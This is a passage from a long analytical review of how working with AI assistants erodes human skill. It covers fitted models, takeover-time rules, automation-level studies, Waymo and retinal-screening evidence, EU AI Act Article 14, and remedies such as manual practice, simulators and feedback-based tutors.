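Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model by dividing a firm's staff into juniors and seniors. In this version, juniors become seniors only through unassisted practice with real consequences, which they can get only on tasks the AI doesn't yet cover. As the AI improves, it covers more of the firm's tasks and leaves fewer for practice. The firm stops producing seniors unless it deliberately gives juniors some of the remaining tasks and makes them answerable for the results.

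In the main scenario, the firm first cuts juniors, because AI covers the routine tasks they used to do. Later the AI also covers some of the seniors' work, which juniors can then do with its help, and the juniors' share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. Output doesn't suffer until 2032, when the firm starts to run short of seniors, and the loss is only 1.5% in 2035. But the firm's capacity for work the AI doesn't cover falls by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050. Someone tracking only output would therefore learn little about whether anyone could still take over from the AI.

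A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how long such a shortage can stay hidden. A department has 30 seniors, one retires each year, and training a replacement takes eight years. If new entrants stop getting enough practice today, people already in training will still replace the retirees for eight years. If the department restarts proper training in the year it first notices a missing senior, the next new senior arrives eight years later. By then, sixteen years after new entrants stopped getting enough practice, the department is short eight of its 30 seniors.

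The department could hire seniors from elsewhere, but only if someone else trains them. Singh and colleagues give an example in which one of two identical firms trains workers and the other hires them. The firm that does no training earns more, 7.73 per worker against 7.47, but if every firm did this, there would be no trained workers to hire.

The dates in Catrinescu's projections deserve little confidence. Catrinescu assumes the speed of AI adoption rather than predicting it, and describes the rate at which AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge as the paper's least well-identified parameter. Catrinescu also assumes that people become senior only through unassisted practice, which is the main claim one would want to test.

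Early labour-market data fit the first stage. In US payroll figures that Catrinescu cites, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The OECD, however, says the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". Even if AI is the cause, a fall in hiring shows only that fewer people are starting, not that those who start fail to become experts.

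### Fitting and testing the models

No one has reliably fitted any of these models to data on people using AI over several years. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their parameters, but their only worked example uses data they made up to illustrate the method. In that example, a person with a skill of 0.70 who delegates a fifth of the tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.8 is already on the way to low skill.

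Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, also link skill to delegation in their model, and they report that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert level. They fit the speed of forgetting to four cases, including the Turkish pupils and the Polish endoscopists. But each fit adjusts one parameter to match one observed number. They acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom, so the fits can't show whether the model is right.

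The fitted speeds also match simple exponential decay in people who have delegated everything. For the Polish doctors, who had not delegated everything, a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week over 12 weeks leaves e^(−0.24), or 79%, of their skill, which matches the 21% relative fall in the study. At the same rate, total reliance for three years would leave about 4%, whereas Okumura's doctors showed no decline over three years with AI. Okumura's doctors presumably did part of their work unaided too, but the comparison shows that we can infer little about later years from a 12-week figure.

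Park and colleagues also fit their model to 20 years of school mathematics scores from 15 countries. They had no figures for how much work pupils delegated to AI, so they used internet adoption as a substitute. A good fit shows that scores and internet use moved together in a way the equations can describe, but many other changes in schools could also explain that pattern. The 85% threshold comes from simulations with assumed values for social pressure and for the share of tasks AI can do. When the equations leave out random variation, the state in which people keep their skill remains stable until AI matches a fully capable person.

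The models do make predictions that could turn out wrong.

| Model | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | How much people delegate early on has no effect on their later skill, once starting skill is taken into account |
| Singh and colleagues | Workers beside an AI that never fails keep their skill with less involvement than workers beside one that sometimes does |
| Caosun and Aral | Managers whose pay depends on results ten years later use AI as heavily as those who will soon leave |
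| Frigerio and colleagues | AI becomes less useful again, and adoption and skill soon return to their earlier levels |
| Catrinescu | Juniors who used AI from the start handle uncovered work as well as earlier juniors did |
| Park and colleagues | Skill declines smoothly as AI improves, with no sudden drop |

It is probably most useful to test whether reliance and skill have one end state or two. An employer could require a randomly chosen half of its new AI users to do most tasks unaided for six months, and then let everyone choose how much to delegate. If there is one end state, the difference in skill between the two halves should fade after the rule ends. If there are two, the difference should last, and it should grow among people who started near the tipping point.

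The employer would need to measure skill on randomly chosen tasks that everyone does without AI, as Huang and Vishnoi recommend, because people who choose which tasks to do without AI may pick only easy ones.

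## Deciding between full automation, assistance and a safe stop

Nobody can yet predict how much skill a person will lose over ten years of working with an assistant, so it makes sense to look first for an arrangement that would still be safe if the person lost most of it. An evaluator can first check whether the assistant can do the whole task within stated limits, and then whether it can stop safely when it reaches them. If it can't do both, a person may have to take over, and the evaluator needs to know how much time they would have to do so.

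### Stated limits and safe stops

The limits might be a set of streets, a range of weather or a type of patient. Within them, the assistant has to fail no more often than a practised person. At that point, nobody needs to rescue its failures. The evaluator should test this where people will use the assistant, because a supplier's figures may not hold there. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, in use in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

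A *safe stop* is a state that the assistant can reach by itself and that doesn't require anyone to take over quickly. A car can often pull over, and a screening program can refer a patient to a specialist. An airliner over the Atlantic has nowhere to stop, so an autopilot that can't continue has to hand over to the crew.

Stopping can also do harm. Suppose a practised person makes 1 harmful error in 10,000 tasks, and an assistant stops on 1 task in 100. If 1 stop in 1,000 leads to harm, the stops cause 0.1 harmful outcomes per 10,000 tasks, and the assistant can cause almost 0.9 more in other ways and still do better than the person. If 1 stop in 50 leads to harm, perhaps because a self-driving car stops in a fast lane, the stops alone cause 2 harmful outcomes per 10,000 tasks, twice the person's rate.

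A safe stop doesn't protect against a silent failure, because the assistant stops only if it detects that something is wrong. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for a similar reason. Engineers of her time thought people had an advantage over machines because human performance declines gradually under strain. She thought this was a bad aim for computers, because a gradual decline is harder for the person monitoring them to notice.

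Someone usually has to finish the task after a safe stop. They have time to look at the situation and ask for help, but they still need the skill to do the task, and the assistant may have stopped because the case was unusual.

### How much time a takeover allows

Bainbridge recommended that if a system fails while no one is closely involved in controlling it, it should shut down automatically, provided that shutting down is simple and cheap. Otherwise, the right arrangement depends on how fast the failure develops.

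| Time before serious harm | What Bainbridge recommended |
|---|---|
| A few seconds, without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the system |
| Longer, but less than several minutes | Manual responses that the operator has overlearned, with automation doing whatever the operator has no time for |
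| Several minutes | A manual response, after the operator has worked out what is happening |

Her example of a very fast failure was a pressurised water nuclear reactor. For the middle row, she required frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the system's failures to be sure the practice covered every type.

By this rule, the Uber car in Tempe needed automatic emergency braking, because it hit Elaine Herzberg only 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. Flight 447 belongs in the middle row, because the aircraft left safe flight within a minute and the crew needed to have practiced the response until it was automatic.

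The rule is approximate, and Bainbridge did not derive it from measured takeover times. The driving studies fit it reasonably well, since reviewers disagreed over whether 7 or 10 seconds was enough for a distracted driver. An evaluator should measure the time from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when the right action would still work. If the alarm comes halfway through that period, the person has only the second half to respond. Even several minutes will not help someone who no longer knows what to do, so the last row still depends on practice.

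### How much the assistant should do

If the task needs a person and there is time for a takeover, the designer still has to decide how much of the task to automate. Hospital software might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. Researchers call this the *degree of automation*, which rises as the software takes on later stages of the task or leaves the person less say at any stage.

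*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the best-known finding about the degree of automation, which is that more automation improves performance while it works but makes people do worse when it fails. The finding comes from their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

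The experiments used very different tasks, so the meta-analysis compared only how the conditions ranked within each experiment. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
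| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how much performance improved or declined. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and all but four of the experiments tested students.

The losses seemed to become much worse when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across that boundary, more automation went with worse performance after a failure, with a correlation of −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore advised leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions if designers are worried about takeovers. It found no level of automation below which the benefits came without losses, which counts against a rule that medium automation is best.

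The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two measured performance after a complete failure, and the same three researchers ran both. People plausibly stay more aware of the situation if they have to choose what to do, but two experiments can't establish exactly where the danger begins.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and they performed no worse when it failed. In other work, they argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave too unpredictably for such a general rule.

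Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation did not fail. It was a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant did not close. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also point out that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the awareness test covered which readings mattered, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch with more automation.

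This reply seems right about the main point. The nuclear study is good evidence that automation can help experts deal with faults in the plant, but it did not test what they do when the automation itself fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect applies to real work.

A newer experiment did make the automation fail. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether each pair would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts.

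The students with more automation resolved about as many of the missed conflicts, but took 12.1 seconds longer on average. A controller with three minutes to separate two aircraft would probably have enough time despite the delay, but a driver with seven seconds would not. The students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they had recently rated their workload above their own average. Evaluators should therefore measure takeover time when people are as busy as they would be at work.

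### From driver assistance to driverless cars

The SAE levels for driving differ mainly in who has to act when the car reaches its limits.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | What happens at the car's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, while the car steers and controls its speed | The driver has to notice and act |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions | The car asks the driver to take over |
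| 4 | The car, in certain conditions | The car reaches a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | The car, anywhere a person could drive | The car never needs a person to take over |

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who turned to other tasks, as level 3 automation allows, were less aware of the situation around them than drivers in full manual control. Drivers who turned to other tasks while using adaptive cruise control were also less aware, but that system manages only speed, so they still have to watch the road.

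Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. By the company's own account, the project tested a motorway driver-assistance system in 2012 and let employees use it on their commutes. The employees had agreed to watch the road the whole time, but many soon stopped watching because the system worked so well. For this reason, the project gave up on driver assistance, skipped the levels of automation at which a driver has to step in, and set out to build a car that would not need a driver. The trial was informal, but its result fits the later evidence on complacency.

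Waymo's cars now work at level 4. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the company's figures for all crashes with injuries as 82% fewer, a difference of 841. These figures include crashes that other road users caused.

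The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes with injuries, when human drivers would have had about 1,026. They also imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Because there were so few of these serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right. According to Clubic, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

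Waymo estimates the human figure from police reports and adds a correction for injury crashes that drivers don't report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own comparison in July 2026, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, counting only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. The institute found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own figure.

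According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Companies must report even minor contact, so their raw crash counts can make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

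A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a weak standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The criticism is fair if the alternative is an attentive driver in a modern car. But Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than average, so even if such a driver had half as many as average, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower.

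The evidence also applies only to the conditions Waymo drives in. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, not motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The evidence doesn't show how they would perform on an icy mountain road, but it doesn't need to, because Waymo can decline to drive there.

Waymo's cars still rely partly on people. Singh and colleagues note that a car contacts a remote specialist for guidance when it meets an ambiguous stretch of road. The specialist's job is much easier than the Tempe operator's, because the car signals when it needs help and can wait for an answer, so the specialist doesn't have to notice a silent failure or brake within a second. The crash figures cover the cars together with their remote staff, so they don't show how well the cars would do without that help.

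Remote help also works only if enough people are free to give it. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars might request help at the same time and block the streets while they waited. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains in Infobae that overall safety figures give too little weight to rare situations and embarrassing traffic jams. An evaluator should therefore ask how many cars can stop simultaneously without causing harm.

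An assistant can be safe without being able to do the task alone in all situations, which for driving would require level 5 automation. Waymo is probably the best evidence of this. Its cars can drive alone only in some situations, but there they seem to be considerably safer than human drivers, without anyone ready to take the wheel.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before a person notices their vision change, so screening programmes photograph it to find people who need treatment. Sánchez describes the main trial of an AI that reads these photographs without a specialist checking its answer. In 900 people with diabetes, the AI detected 87.2% of those with retinal disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

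The task is narrow enough to automate fully. The AI checks a standard kind of photograph for one disease and decides only whether the patient should see a specialist. If it finds signs of disease, or the picture is too poor to read, its safe stop is to refer the patient to a specialist, who can examine them days or weeks later without relying on the AI's answer.

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 200 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the AI would refer 174 of those 200 and miss 26. It would also refer 74 healthy people, so about 70% of those referred would have the disease. Wrong referrals waste time and cause worry, but the specialist can correct them.

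The 26 missed patients are silent failures, about 3.4% of the people the AI cleared. Nobody examines them until their next screening, which may be soon enough for those whose disease progresses slowly, but not for everyone. The AI met the targets its developers had agreed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. An evaluator would also want to know how many of the same patients a practised specialist would have missed. In a clinic with no specialist, the realistic alternative may be no screening at all, which would be a much lower standard for the AI to exceed.

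High accuracy alone doesn't make a task suitable for full automation. In another trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76% with its help and 74% without. Adding a doctor didn't make the model's answers safer. But the cases were already written up, whereas someone treating a real patient has to decide what to ask and examine. The trial is also no evidence that GPT-4 would recognise a case it couldn't handle and refer it.

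### Dividing work when nobody has to hurry

When people have hours or days to do a task, the order in which the person and the AI work may matter more than takeover time. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models engineers looking for hazards in a new product, such as a home-care robot for elderly people. The "competence shadow" is the way a person's thinking narrows after they see an AI's analysis. An engineer who reads an AI's list of collisions and mechanical faults may never think about how someone with dementia would react to the robot's warnings.

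The model assumes that a person alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. It compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| People and the AI work separately, then someone combines the results | 88% |
| People do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| A person does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

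In the first arrangement, Siddique assumes that the AI's list limits the reviewer to 80% of the possible hazards, that only 30% of the reviewer's effort goes into looking for new ones, and that the reviewer keeps 70% of the findings the AI didn't make. Managers also allow less time, which reduces the reviewer's ability to 60% of normal. Multiplying these figures by the reviewer's original 85% gives only about an 8.6% chance of finding a hazard the AI missed.

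This is the same calculation as q(1 − r), where q is 0.35 because the AI misses 35% of hazards, and r is assumed to be 0.086. The person alone misses 15%, so r would have to be at least 0.57 for the pair to do as well. If r stays at 0.086, the AI has to find about 84% of the hazards by itself, nearly as many as the person. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but the paper's formula gives about 84%.

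The 88% figure for separate work is based on three people and an AI, and most of the advantage comes from the extra people. With one person and the AI, the same formula gives about 84%, slightly less than the 85% assumed for the person. Three people still do much better working separately than reviewing the AI's analysis, where they would find only 73% between them.

Using the AI only for formatting can't improve the analysis. At best it saves time without doing harm, provided the paperwork really is separate from the reasoning about safety.

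When the person goes first, the AI can only add to what they found, but this protects the result only if the person gets as much time as before. If a tighter deadline cut the share they found themselves from 85% to 76.5%, the AI's additions would bring the total to only 84%, which is less than the person used to find alone. A manager who introduced the AI to save time could therefore lose the benefit.

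Siddique chose all these values for illustration and did not measure them in real safety work, so the percentages are not a forecast. The model also counts only missed hazards and assumes that reviewers never delete a correct one. The general concern is still reasonable, since the nurses in the Ohio State study did worse after seeing a misleading prediction.

The MASAI trial, a large Swedish breast-screening trial described by Sánchez, shows that people can do well with AI support during the reading itself. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readings, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), so there was no sign that less reading led to more missed cancers. The trial measured radiologists with a working AI and doesn't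 show how they would read without it several years later. Still, its results count against any general rule that people should never see the AI's answer first.

Two of Siddique's arrangements have a further advantage that the model leaves out. If people do their own analysis before seeing the AI's, they keep practising the whole task, and comparing the two analyses shows what each missed.

### What Article 14 requires

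Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
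- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July delayed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars and civil aircraft come under separate legislation, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

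Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to be able to do the task without the AI. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test of unaided performance. Someone who can't do the task is sometimes unable to judge when to override the system, but a nurse may be able to see that an infusion pump is behaving dangerously, and stop it, without being able to calculate the correct dose.

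An organisation could therefore plausibly comply with Article 14 by appointing someone who can recognise a malfunction and press stop. That may be enough if stopping is safe. But if a patient still needs a diagnosis that afternoon, the organisation also needs someone who can make it without the AI, and has to test for that skill even though Article 14 doesn't require this.

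## Keeping the person able to take over

An airliner over the ocean can't stop safely, so someone on board has to stay able to fly it. If distraction is the problem, handing control back from time to time can renew a person's attention. Practicing without the assistant keeps a skill from fading, and simulating rare cases prepares people for situations they don't meet in their normal work.

None of these remedies can replace the others. A pilot who lands by hand every week keeps his feel for the controls but doesn't learn how to handle blocked airspeed probes. A simulator session on blocked probes won't stop his mind wandering on a quiet flight three months later. And a pilot who has forgotten the procedure for unreliable airspeed won't remember it just because he is paying attention.

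### Handing the task back for a while

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested the remedy for distraction with the same kind of cockpit simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment. Automation again handled the engine gauges and sometimes failed, this time over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. For the rest, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

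All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups given the task back detected significantly more. This suggests that they had lost attention rather than skill, since people are unlikely to relearn a forgotten skill in ten minutes.

Only about 40 minutes of the experiment remained, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. If it wore off after 40 minutes, people would need to do the task by hand for ten minutes in every 50, or a fifth of the time. Giving the task back only to people who monitor poorly would require less manual work overall, but a good assistant rarely fails, so identifying them would require staged failures.

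*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reviews this kind of design for the US nuclear regulator, covering systems that change how much they do in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. These systems generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. They also helped operators notice and recover from its failures, although the research on this was limited. Systems that respond to high workload presumably take work away from the operator, so these results are only partly evidence for giving work back.

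Varying people's duties may also help, provided they do one thing at a time. In the 1993 experiment, people missed failures because they had other tasks to do at the same time. It is better for two people to take turns, with one watching while the other does something else. The vigilance experiments suggest swapping about every half hour. But operators in the control rooms Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, so their watches would probably have to overlap.

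Planting extra failures to keep people alert is riskier. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. If an assistant fails on 1 task in 1,000 and a hospital plants an error in 1 task in 50, staff will see it fail about 20 times as often as it really does. Occasional tests should do less damage, especially if the software reveals at once that the error was planted, as airport screening systems do.

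### Flying by hand to stay in practice

Aviation has the longest experience of asking people to practise without their assistant. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that in 2013 the US regulator, the FAA, responded to a rise in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include hand-flying in both normal flights and training. Park and colleagues cite a second notice, from 2017, and say that both recommend more hand-flying when workload is low.

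Airlines don't have to follow these notices. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also couldn't easily find out how often pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, it could hardly tell whether its advice had changed what pilots did, let alone improved their flying.

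Some evidence suggests that practice helps pilots keep their manual flying skills. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, which Gan and Gan summarise, recent practice predicted how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand better than total experience or time since flight school did. Casner's 747 study found no significant link with recent practice, but it had only 16 pilots. The larger study did not assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so its result may reflect other differences between short-haul pilots, who make more landings, and long-haul pilots.

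Some rules set a minimum amount of recent practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The pilot flying on Flight 447 made 16 landings in six months, or about eight every 90 days, so he would probably have met this rule easily. Meeting it would not have given him any practice at flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

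The rules for US reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who works less must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The test is important because an operator could spend all those shifts watching automatic systems run the plant.

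### How often to practise

The right interval between practice sessions depends on how fast the skill fades and how low it can safely fall. Suppose a session brings someone's score on a test of unaided performance up to 100, and the score must never drop below 80. If the person loses a share d of the remaining skill each month, the longest safe interval in months is

t = ln(80/100) / ln(1 − d)

With an assumed loss of 5% a month, t is about 4.4 months, so the organisation schedules a session every four months. The table shows what happens to that schedule if the assumed rate is wrong.

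| True monthly loss | Longest safe interval | Lowest score with a session every four months | Share of time below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8.8 months | 90 | 0% |
| 5% | 4.4 months | 81 | 0% |
| 10% | 2.1 months | 66 | 47% |

If the person forgets half as fast as assumed, the organisation pays for about twice as many sessions as it needs. If he forgets twice as fast, he spends nearly half his time below the minimum, and nobody will know without testing him. So when the rate is uncertain and a failed takeover could kill someone, it is safer to start with frequent sessions and space them out later.

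Testing people before they practise at each session can also help to correct the schedule. Suppose they average 70 after four months, instead of the 81 expected from the assumed rate of loss. They are then losing about 8.5% a month, and the interval between sessions should shrink to two and a half months. The test should cover a group, because one person's score usually varies too much to reveal a small decline.

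A person may need to practice some skills more often than others. Pilots forget procedures and fault-finding sooner than aircraft handling. If, for example, they lost 10% of their fault-finding skill a month and 2.5% of their handling skill, they would need to practice fault-finding about four times as often.

The organisation also has to allow for the time it takes to arrange extra training after the assistant fails. In an example from Gan and Gan, 10% of skill disappears each period and new training takes four periods to count. The existing skill goes through three rounds of loss in the meantime, so the organisation has to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the skill it needs. In the four-month example, a two-month delay would mean that everyone needed a score of at least 88.6 when the assistant failed, which cuts the longest safe interval from 4.4 months to about 2.4.

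These calculations assume that every session restores the skill completely and that people lose the same share every month. Both assumptions are probably too simple. If a session brought people back only to 95, they would need another after about 3.4 months. But repeated practice may slow later forgetting, which would allow longer gaps between sessions.

Park and colleagues simulated requiring people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI, and the results were much less encouraging. With an AI at 0.9 on their capability scale, human capability settled at about 0.16 without such a rule. Requiring 10% of tasks without AI raised it to 0.22, 20% raised it to 0.31, and 40% raised it to 0.53. Each extra 10% helped more than the one before, so a small quota achieved little. However, the simulation used assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and nobody knows whether real people need two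 days of unaided work a week or three days a year.

### Simulating rare cases

Practising on everyday work can't prepare people for faults that almost never occur in it. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, and said that anyone who found this laughable had to provide a simulator. The type of simulator depends on what people need to learn. A very basic one can teach how a process normally behaves. Still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults, but only if the fault shows once the control panel readings are steady and there is time to wait for that. To learn fast, accurate reactions, people need a simulator that closely resembles the real plant.

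Simulators can teach some skills well. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. They add that someone still has to check, task by task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases that come up in routine work.

It also matters whether trainees know what is coming. The pilots of Flight 447 had practised stalls when they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Bainbridge suggested using simulators for unlikely events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't, which would also give the trainee practice in working out what has gone wrong.

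The main limit, which Bainbridge pointed out, is that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would respond to it. She proposed teaching general problem-solving strategies but gave no measurements of how well that works. A training department could get some idea by writing 20 fault scenarios, training people on 15, and testing them on the other five. People who do well only on the 15 have learned to handle just those faults. Those who also pass the other five have still been tested only on faults that somebody could imagine.

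Training can also cover the situations that people's own mistakes lead to. Srivastava and colleagues designed driving assistance that estimates how much better a learner would do in each situation with help than without it. The software steers the learner towards situations where the difference is large and reduces its help there, because situations where help makes little difference are too easy or too hard to teach much. A learner racing driver would therefore practise recovering after drifting wide.

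In two driving-simulator studies with 60 people in total, one on racing and one on parallel parking, learners' unaided skill improved, in the best case, seven times as much as with ordinary shared control. They also had half as many collisions as people practising alone. The studies are evidence that assistance doesn't have to cause never-skilling, but they tested only learners and don't show that it can maintain an expert's skill for years.

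### Assistants that leave people some of the work

Other researchers have tried to make people learn more from the assistant they use every day. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI, which they knew was coming. Most practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if they asked for it.

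After each problem, one group saw feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. Another group earned points based on how much help they had requested. A correct answer earned ten points if they had worked it out themselves, but only one if they had asked for the full solution. A further group received both the feedback and the points.

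| Practice condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Together, the two feedback groups scored about 65%, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without feedback. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. People who had just asked for one did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The points made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their test scores. The points had no cash value, so a cash bonus might work differently.

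The result is promising but fragile. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.026 for asking for answers and 0.030 for test scores. Two-sided tests would put both just above the usual 0.05 limit. Part of the gap also comes from the poor scores of the group that had only the points. The feedback groups did about as well as people who had never had AI, so, like the guided tutor in Turkey, feedback may at best prevent a loss. Everyone took the test in the same session, so we don't know whether people would still read the feedback after a month of seeing it every day.

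Explanations can also teach if they address what the person probably got wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose suitable exercise for others. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive one predicts what a typical person would choose and explains only how the AI's choice differs. It might say, for example, why swimming suits someone with bad knees better than running does.

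People who saw contrastive explanations became significantly better at deciding alone than those who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The advantage over contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. The experiment tested short-term learning, not whether experienced people keep a skill.

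In another group, people made their own choice first, and the AI then explained how its choice differed from theirs. They learned about as much as people who were shown, before deciding, how the AI's choice differed from the one they were predicted to make, but they felt less competent and less in control. Earlier experiments that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, though they tend to dislike it. Deciding first could plausibly also protect people from forgetting their skills, but these experiments didn't test that, because nobody in them worked that way for months.

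### Measures that organisations use or propose

Workplaces have begun to adopt rules without waiting for trials to test them. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that people must handle alone before they get access to AI, staged access, and protocols in which people commit to a judgement before using AI. They report that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

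Similar advice is common in medicine. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper on what medicine can learn from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* wanted a required amount of work without AI. For example, a radiologist would keep outlining structures on scans by hand, and younger doctors would redo some of the AI's work. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes regular rotations in which military and aerospace operators work without algorithms. It also proposes that organisations report people's unaided performance alongside the state of their equipment.

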